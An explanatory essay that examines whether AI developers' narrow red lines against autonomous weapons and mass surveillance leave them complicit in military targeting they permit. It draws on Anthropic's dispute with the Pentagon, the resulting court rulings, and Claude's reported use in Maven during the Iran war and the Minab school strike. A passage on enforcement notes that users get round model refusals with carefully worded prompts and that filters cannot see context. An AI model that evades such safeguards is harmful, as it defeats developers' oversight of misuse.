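# Whether narrow AI usage-policy red lines leave developers complicit in what they permit

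## Usage policies and the elements of complicity

Companies that build large AI models set rules on what their customers may do with them. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a public dispute with the US military over two such rules, its bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its rival OpenAI has similar bans. Both companies have been willing to let the military use their models for much of the work that leads up to a strike. Complicity means responsibility for helping someone else do wrong, and critics ask whether a developer that refuses a few extreme uses is complicit in the wrongs its customers commit through the uses it allows.

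Suppose a developer sets a red line, a use it says it will refuse regardless of the customer or price, against its model firing weapons, but lets the model sort intelligence and propose targets. An officer approves one of its proposals, and a missile destroys a building that was in fact a school. (A strike did hit a school in Minab during the war in Iran, but how much AI had to do with it is a separate question.) The developer has kept its red line because a human made the decision, but its model still helped select the school as a target.

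The supposition resembles actual usage terms. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI writes that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though it wants closer scrutiny of them and will not support systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude.

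### How a usage policy binds, and whom

A usage policy is a developer's binding set of rules on what its model may be used for. Developers also publish model cards, which describe what a model is meant for, but Klyman (2024) pointed out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that nobody can enforce a model card as a contract.

Most users accept the policy as part of the terms of service when they open an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and people who use another company's software that includes Claude. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download has no accounts to attach terms to, so it writes the restrictions into a copyright licence, as Meta did with Llama 2. Such a licence binds users more weakly,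 partly because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all. Large customers, especially governments, negotiate their own contracts.

In April 2024, before military use became the dominant question, Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 prohibited illegal content, and 26 mentioned misinformation, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons and only seven surveillance. OpenAI had reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses that January. Klyman also noted that a developer with a weapons ban might still negotiate a private contract with a weapons maker, and the public would then know less than the two parties about which uses were permitted.

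Developers now announce such exceptions openly. Anthropic's public policy, whose current version the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, is far stricter than the company's two red lines. It rules out software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the tracking of people for battlefield management. But Anthropic reserves the right to tailor the restrictions by contract to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, similarly prohibit weapons development or use and require the company's approval for national security work, but allow case-by-case exceptions for particular partners.

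An ordinary subscriber may not use either company's model to pick a target, but a military customer with the right contract may. The red lines are what remains of the general ban after the exceptions. This matters for complicity because someone at the company considered the customer and the use, and agreed, so the developer cannot easily describe its help as general-purpose supply, the sale of one product to everyone on the same terms.

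### How developers enforce the rules

A developer can train the model itself to refuse. Klyman distinguishes the usage policy, which governs the user's conduct, from the model behaviour policy, which governs the model's. A model behaviour policy is one way to build the usage policy into the product. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said its commercial model behaviour standards were designed to prevent its models from facilitating violence, persecution and mass domestic surveillance.

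The developer can also use software to filter requests and answers, and have staff review what it flags. OpenAI relies heavily on these safeguards in its Pentagon contract, described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It provides the model only through the cloud, runs the filters itself and involves staff with security clearances. Another option is to cut the customer off. Anthropic's policy allows it to warn a user, or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI says it could terminate the Pentagon contract if the government broke the terms, but that it does not expect this to happen.

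All of this depends on the developer being able to see what the customer is doing, and a company that has released its weights mostly cannot. Users of hosted models get around refusals with carefully worded prompts. In classified work, the public has to take the developer's word. The Intercept (2026), reporting on the OpenAI contract, told its readers not to expect proof that the red lines would hold. A more basic difficulty is that a filter may well detect a request to rank targets, but the text of the request may not show whether the building at a given set of coordinates is a school.

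The customer may regard enforcement as the danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its two bans. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking an operation. A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety.

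Klyman also makes the more critical point that usage policies move responsibility from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licences even require the user to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over the user's use of the model. This clause settles whether Meta or the user pays, but the third party never signed it, and it leaves open whether Meta helped to cause the harm.

### The three elements

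In law, the principal is the person who commits a wrong, and an accomplice is someone who is responsible for helping. *Artificial Guilt*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, makes the same distinction between primary liability, for the person who does the act, and secondary liability, for those who assist, encourage or conspire. Complicity by assistance has three elements, which the following example illustrates. A woman lends her car to her cousin, who drives to a bank and robs it.

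The first element is a wrong committed by the principal, in this case the robbery. If the cousin had gone shopping instead, there would be no wrong for her to be complicit in.

Complicity also requires a contribution. Her loan contributed to the robbery because he drove the car there and used it to get away. If he had left it in the garage and taken the bus, the loan would not have contributed, whatever she thought she was lending the car for.

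The last is a mental element, which concerns what she knew or wanted. If he told her that he needed to move a sofa, and she believed him, she is not complicit. If he told her about the bank, she probably is. The harder cases fall in between, such as when she half guessed and took care not to ask. Courts disagree about how much help and how much knowledge complicity requires.

In the school case, the principal would be the officer who orders an unlawful strike, or the state whose forces carry it out. The contribution would be the model's sorting and ranking, and the mental element would depend on what people at the company knew and intended. A usage policy doesn't change the principal's crime. It reduces the developer's contribution by removing one kind of help, but leaves the others. On the mental element, it can count for or against the developer. OpenAI forbids the use of its services to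 facilitate war crimes, which is some evidence that it does not want them, but a contract that allows targeting work is some evidence that it knew what the model would be doing. The weight of the prohibition as evidence would depend on what else the company had been told about the intended use.

### No accomplice without a principal

Complicity is derivative, meaning that an accomplice's liability depends on the principal's wrong. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a would-be bank robber who gets help from an AI agent and from people hired to do small tasks. If he gets this help and then drops the plan, the helpers, including the agent's developer, would generally escape prosecution. The paper notes an exception for encouragement, where words can be enough for liability even if no robbery follows.

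If the officer honestly and reasonably believed that the school was a barracks, there may be no war crime, however many people died. Without a crime, the developer of the military AI cannot be an accomplice.

The developer might still have done something wrong itself. If its model misread an old satellite image, and its staff knew that the model tended to make such errors, the complaint would be that the company sold a dangerous product. That is primary liability, which does not derive from another party's wrongdoing. Indiana prosecutors used this theory when they charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the defect and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Either primary liability or complicity can succeed as a claim where the other fails, so it helps to know which one a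 critic is making.

### Four questions that share a word

"Complicit" is also a word that people use in several kinds of argument at once.

The narrowest sense of complicity concerns the criminal liability of individuals. A prosecutor has to prove the elements against a particular person, such as an executive or an engineer, and the penalty can be prison. Some countries also prosecute companies, as the Ford case shows. In civil cases against companies, victims sue for money and the standard of proof is lower, but these claims can still be hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit under a US antiterrorism statute, the Supreme Court held that supplying generic services which bad actors later misuse does not amount to aiding and abetting.

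States can also be responsible to other states, both for what their own forces do and for helping another state's forces break the law. This responsibility carries no prison sentence and does not extend to the developer, though the developer's software may be the help that the state provided.

Moral blame can reach further than any of these. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that companies that effectively act as arms of a state and assist genocide through algorithmic systems share political responsibility for it. It also argues that engineers have a professional responsibility to ensure that others do not use their algorithms to violate human rights. Both claims concern what people owe one another, so a prosecutor's failure to prove intent would not refute them.

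The criminal, civil and moral answers can differ for the same event. A court might acquit the woman who lent the car, an injured bank clerk might win damages from her, and her neighbours might think she should have asked what it was for. Likewise, a developer's acquittal would not show that it had behaved well, and a strong moral case against it would not be enough to establish legal liability.

### Where the red line falls in the kill chain

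How much help a ban on autonomous weapons removes depends on where in the process it applies. Militaries call that process the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps:

- Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
- Fix: analysts confirm what it is and exactly where it is.
- Track: sensors keep it in view.
- Target: staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and the law of war, estimate the harm to bystanders and obtain approval to attack.
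- Engage: the order goes to the weapon's operator, who attacks. *This is the step that a ban on fully autonomous weapons touches.*
- Assess: analysts work out what the strike did.

The list describes targets that come up during an operation. Planners usually begin work on scheduled strikes three or four days ahead, but the steps are essentially the same. The steps do not always happen one at a time, since an armed drone may find and fix a target almost simultaneously.

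The ban is a final-step prohibition, a rule that forbids only the last act in a harmful process, although strictly it also covers a small part of the fourth step. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Pentagon's directive on the subject defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The ban therefore covers selection only when the machine both selects and attacks without a human intervening. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* puts the boundary in the same place, describing a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Once a human approves the choice, the ban no longer applies, even if software found the building, identified it and recommended the strike.

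However, when a strike kills children in a school by mistake, the error has usually occurred before the order reaches the operator. A person or program has misidentified the building at the fix step, or failed to find it on the no-strike list at the target step.

The earlier steps are also major work. During the 2011 air campaign over Libya, a single Air Force support centre developed about 75% of the targets and more than 90% of those for Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded the US air forces for Africa. The centre supported the campaign's commanders from the rear. People did this work, and they needed sensitive intelligence and newly written procedures. In July 2026, Just Security cited the war in Iran as evidence that AI was already automating or advising on parts of the kill chain before and after the shot.

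## What the red lines forbid and what they permit

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have all agreed at some point to supply models to the US military. Their public usage policies differ widely on weapons, but the terms they negotiated with the Pentagon are more alike. How much those terms permit depends on a few qualifying words such as "fully", "domestic" and "independently".

### The public policies

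Anthropic has the most detailed policy of the four. Besides the ban on targeting software, it prohibits using Claude to develop, design or test weapons, or to mount them on drones. It also prohibits monitoring a person's location, communications or associations without consent, and lists facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. Police may not use Claude even to suggest whom to investigate or arrest. OpenAI's policy is shorter but prohibits similar uses. Its weapons ban includes conventional weapons, and it also prohibits real-time biometric identification of people in public places.

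Google's and xAI's policies contain much less about war. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not name weapons, but it bans content that facilitates violence and forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. xAI's policy, which now appears under the company name SpaceXSI (2026), has one weapons clause, covering biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. It forbids espionage and stalking but does not mention surveillance. The only rule that could cover choosing targets is a general ban on critically harming human life.

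### The terms for the military

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has required a clause allowing "any lawful use" in every contract through which it buys AI services. Defense Secretary Hegseth imposed the requirement in a memorandum of 9 January, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, so a developer that wants a red line has to negotiate it as an exception.

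xAI accepted this standard for its model Grok, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported in February. Congress did not have the text: in March the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that she had asked the Pentagon for a copy. Google's agreement for classified work, which it confirmed in April, permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse that kind of deal. OpenAI's contract has "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's terms date from before the memorandum.

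| Developer | On autonomous weapons | On surveillance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (as of January 2026) | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| OpenAI | Model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | OpenAI |
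| Google | Model "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control" | The same sentence covers "domestic mass surveillance" | The Next Web |
| xAI | Contract text not public | Contract text not public | Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren |

Anthropic's weapons ban, as the company explained it in a public statement on 26 February, covers only fully autonomous weapons. In the same passage, Anthropic described partially autonomous weapons, like those now used in Ukraine, as vital. The red line therefore allows Claude to rank targets for an officer's approval.

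OpenAI's contract says the model may not *independently* "direct" autonomous weapons, but only where some other rule requires human control. If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to operate without a human, this sentence would not stop the model from directing it. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The passage OpenAI published only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the sentence about human control carries no date. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, and OpenAI provides it only through the cloud. That is a real obstacle for a drone that loses contact with its base, but probably less of one for a weapon with a reliable data link.

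OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) extended the company's new national security principles to its existing Pentagon work. Under those principles, human judgment over force "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. Read alone, this standard seems to permit a system that picks out and attacks individual vehicles within preset limits, which would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. OpenAI regards the principles and the contract's red lines as consistent.

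Google's clause covers an earlier stage of the kill chain because it mentions target selection. But it applies to target selection only when "appropriate" oversight is absent, and "should not be used for" is weaker than the usual contractual "shall not". The sentence is also ambiguous, so the oversight condition may apply to surveillance too, which would allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and apparently must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google maintains that it has the same red lines as OpenAI. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed, calling the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions",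 according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The surveillance terms protect people by nationality or location. Anthropic's red line covers only *mass* surveillance of Americans, so it leaves the military free to use Claude on the communications of people abroad, or to follow one particular American where the law allows. The omission of foreigners matters most for military targeting, because almost all the people in danger from American strikes live outside the United States, and a ban on domestic surveillance does little to keep a model out of the intelligence work that finds them.

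OpenAI's surveillance clause was at first weaker than Anthropic's but became wider in one respect. The original contract ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, two days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published an amendment that prohibits "intentionally" tracking Americans at any scale, including with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Because the clause covers only intentional tracking, it would not cover a risk Anthropic had raised in its own negotiations, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

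The contract's wording is also limited to "U.S. persons", which in American intelligence law means mainly citizens and permanent residents, so it leaves out a foreign student in Boston. OpenAI's principles would cover the student, because they define domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or anyone else within its jurisdiction.

The word "lawful" has the most effect on what the red lines permit. OpenAI told Amnesty International that its Pentagon contract also prohibits illegal activity. On paper, that excludes every crime a developer might be accused of assisting, but the military judges whether a strike is lawful before it happens, and the developer learns of a mistake afterwards, if at all. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, argued that a standard of all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to civilian harm and violations of civil liberties,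 and she pointed to the vast commercial datasets on Americans that the Pentagon buys.

Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) argues that even Anthropic's exceptions are mostly legal risk management and "map directly onto existing legal frameworks". If so, they would add little to a lawful-use clause. The argument roughly fits the weapons ban, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions. But it doesn't fit the surveillance ban, because Anthropic's complaint was that current law permits too much.

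### From a military ban to case-by-case approval

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a line against military uses that had been part of a broader ban on activity with a high risk of physical harm, as Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the revision only as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services.

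By October 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The November 2026 version extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. Military customers, who were once banned, must now apply for approval. OpenAI attributes its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment.

Anthropic loosened its restrictions by contract. By June 2024, its public policy included a clause that lets the company tailor restrictions for government customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection by January 2026. The public rules, however, became stricter. ConductAtlas recorded new weapons provisions in the version that took effect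 in November 2026.

The Pentagon also got less supervision than commercial customers do. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Anthropic therefore relied on the Pentagon's promise to observe the two red lines.

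OpenAI argues that its own filters and staff with security clearances protect the same red lines better than a usage policy alone. But closer supervision has a drawback for a developer worried about complicity, because staff who can see the requests may also learn what the military is doing with the answers.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic over a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the sequence from emails and testimony. The Pentagon wanted every usage restriction removed, and Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop two. From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. A section of Hegseth's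 January memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" turned the Pentagon's position in these talks into a general rule.

Anthropic had a different main reason for each exception. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave, and to mass surveillance because of civil liberties. Anthropic pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the one to surveillance, by making surveillance more effective. Neither objection concerns whether strikes that a human approves are lawful.

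The government's objection was about who decides how the military uses Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that the Pentagon had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He could say this because the xAI deal, reported the day before, gave the Pentagon an alternative to Claude, which had been the only model on the military's classified systems.

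Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

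Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and noted that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A day later, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated that the company supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions. That is probably the plainest public account of what Anthropic would permit.

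The objection to a vendor's veto is serious. Elected officials, unlike software suppliers, answer for a war, and a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier who might withdraw at a critical moment. OpenAI accepts much of this, since its principles leave hard tradeoffs over force to governments that answer to their publics and follow the rule of law. In Anthropic's case, however, the worry about withdrawal was weak. The government argued that the company had backdoor access to its deployed models, then backed away from the claim. That left a contractual limit on two uses, which the Pentagon knew about in advance, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

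At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order and announced it the next day. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. But OpenAI had accepted the lawful-purposes clause and written its limits largely in terms of existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even for uses the law allowed.

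### What the courts decided

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* recounts. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, responding to Anthropic's emergency motion in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, declined to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

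On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment (a decision without a trial) on almost all its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, and had violated the Fifth Amendment by not giving the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and violated 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

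By then the government's case was that it could not trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin did not believe that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, because immediately after the designation it was still pursuing a contract and said "we are very close here". She added that the Pentagon was still free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September concerned the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, Judge Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Croxton (2026) noted in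 *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments.

Besides the statutes, the courts disagreed about how much the model's unpredictability mattered. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin knew that argument too, but the government had conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The conflict may not last, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

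Neither court decided whether Anthropic was complicit. Nobody had alleged that it helped the military commit a wrong, and no victim of a strike was a party. Lin asked whether the government had punished speech, skipped a required procedure or exceeded its statutory authority, and the D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers. A judge can protect a company's right to criticise the government without approving the uses the company permits, or uphold a minister's power to exclude a supplier without finding that the supplier was wrong to refuse. The undisputed facts in the San Francisco case would help a later claimant more. They include that Anthropic permitted foreign intelligence analysis, which bears on what it contributed, and that it had no direct view of the Pentagon's use, which bears on what it knew.

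## What models have done before the final decision

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The US military reportedly used Claude in the attack anyway. The campaign is the best-documented case so far of a commercial language model being used in the earlier steps of targeting, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines allow. On the first day, a missile destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. Reporters have learned a lot about the targeting system that used Claude and about the mistake behind the strike, but nobody has publicly shown a connection between the two.

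### Claude inside Maven

Claude was used in the war through the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models find possible targets in the images and draw a yellow box around each one. A user can pick a target, compare the weapons available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

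Language models, added later, let staff question the system in ordinary English. They also search for patterns across the thousands of detections the vision models produce. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. According to CSIS, Anthropic's models had done all of Maven's language work up to the spring of 2026.

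Little of what Claude did in Iran is on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The Washington Post, which quoted him in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), got no comment from Anthropic or Palantir.

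Press reports citing anonymous sources describe the specific tasks. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, and its AI tools also assessed strikes afterwards. Two people familiar with the system said that pairing Maven with Claude had sped up the campaign. The Wall Street Journal attributed more to Claude itself, namely "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). According to the technology site The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

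Most of these reports describe Maven as a whole, and Claude is only one part of it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on, since Maven could fuse data and assess damage before language models existed. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as an interface that coordinates other modules and does not recommend targets. This conflicts with the Journal's report of "target identification", and probably only the Pentagon's own records could settle the matter. In both accounts, Claude made the earlier steps faster.

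Central Command has been much more open about numbers. It counted 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, 5,500 by 11 March and 13,000 by 6 April. The average over those 38 days is about 340 a day, so the pace of the first day did not last. We also can't tell from the first day's pace how long anyone spent on each target, because the two countries had prepared long lists in advance. The Israeli military said "thousands of hours" of work went into them.

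*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites less certain reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours in recent operations, and that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of them. If these reports refer to the opening of the Iran war, the first figure is hard to reconcile with Central Command's count of 5,500 after twelve days, unless it includes Israeli strikes or the campaign nearly stopped after four days.

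### The Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of that base. Satellite images the Post examined show that a wall had separated the two since 2015. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and its play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

28 February was a school day, and Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that staff began phoning parents to collect their children when news came that bombs were falling on Tehran. The missiles arrived while families were still on their way. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a father who lost two sons, aged seven and eight, told the Post that he had reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards.

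Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video of the attack appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Just Security counted three missiles hitting the compound. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings but could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

The death tolls differ, partly because Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. The New York Times (2026) and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported the highest figures, which came from Iranian sources. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, probably has the most reliable count because it spent months establishing the names of the dead.

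| Who counted | Killed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, same day | At least 108, probably an undercount | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, next day | About 150 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, later | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, in another report | At least 168 children and 14 teachers | CNN |
| Iranian officials | At least 175, most of them children | The New York Times |
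| Just Security | At least 165 | Just Security |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, with 157 identified (123 children and 34 adults) | Associated Press |

On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that the United States carried out the strike by mistake. Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked it. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the military had confused the two.

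A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed the targets never received this information. The Pentagon's no-strike lists, which are meant to protect such places, were also out of date. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said the office had been updating them until Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, whose account Woodcock and Dorsey take from a Sky documentary, alleged that target records went unreviewed for years, although the rules required a review every three to five years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

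The administration had still not accepted responsibility by the autumn. "I don't think it was us," Trump said in June. In October, DeCamp (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials meant to withhold the investigation's findings until after the November elections, in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The public account of the mistake therefore depends heavily on leaks.

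### The missing link to a model

The Post reported that Maven identified targets for the campaign and, separately, that the school was on a US target list. It did not establish that Maven had put the school there or that Claude had handled the record. A former senior defence official warned the paper against assuming that AI was involved, saying it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a list. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and Claude reached the military's classified networks only after November 2024. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

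Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but they argue that AI "folded that faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale" and left less opportunity to check it. Defense One similarly concludes that the military was targeting faster than it could verify. Three people who know the vetting process gave this some support, telling the Post that older targets may not have had an updated review, given the speed and scale of the operation. The argument is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but its application to this one building is inferred from Maven's general role. An old database entry could also have misled officers working with paper maps.

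It is also possible that the record passed through Maven and nothing in the system flagged the playground. Maven would then have failed to prevent the mistake, which is a weaker charge than causing it.

Some critics have gone further than the evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to Minab. If the only link is that Claude was part of a system in use that day, the allegation is only about whom Anthropic works with.

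Reporters have linked an AI detection to a particular strike in an older case. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's vision software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. A human made the final decision in that case too, but the commander might never have considered an attack if the software had not detected the vehicle. No language model was involved, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

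### Amodei's answers to Bloomberg

In June, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role at Minab. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He said he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". Bloomberg reported that he said the use had not violated the company's policies. A short news digest, *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls* (Paul, 2026), quotes him as referring to a "use case that doesn't even violate our red lines".

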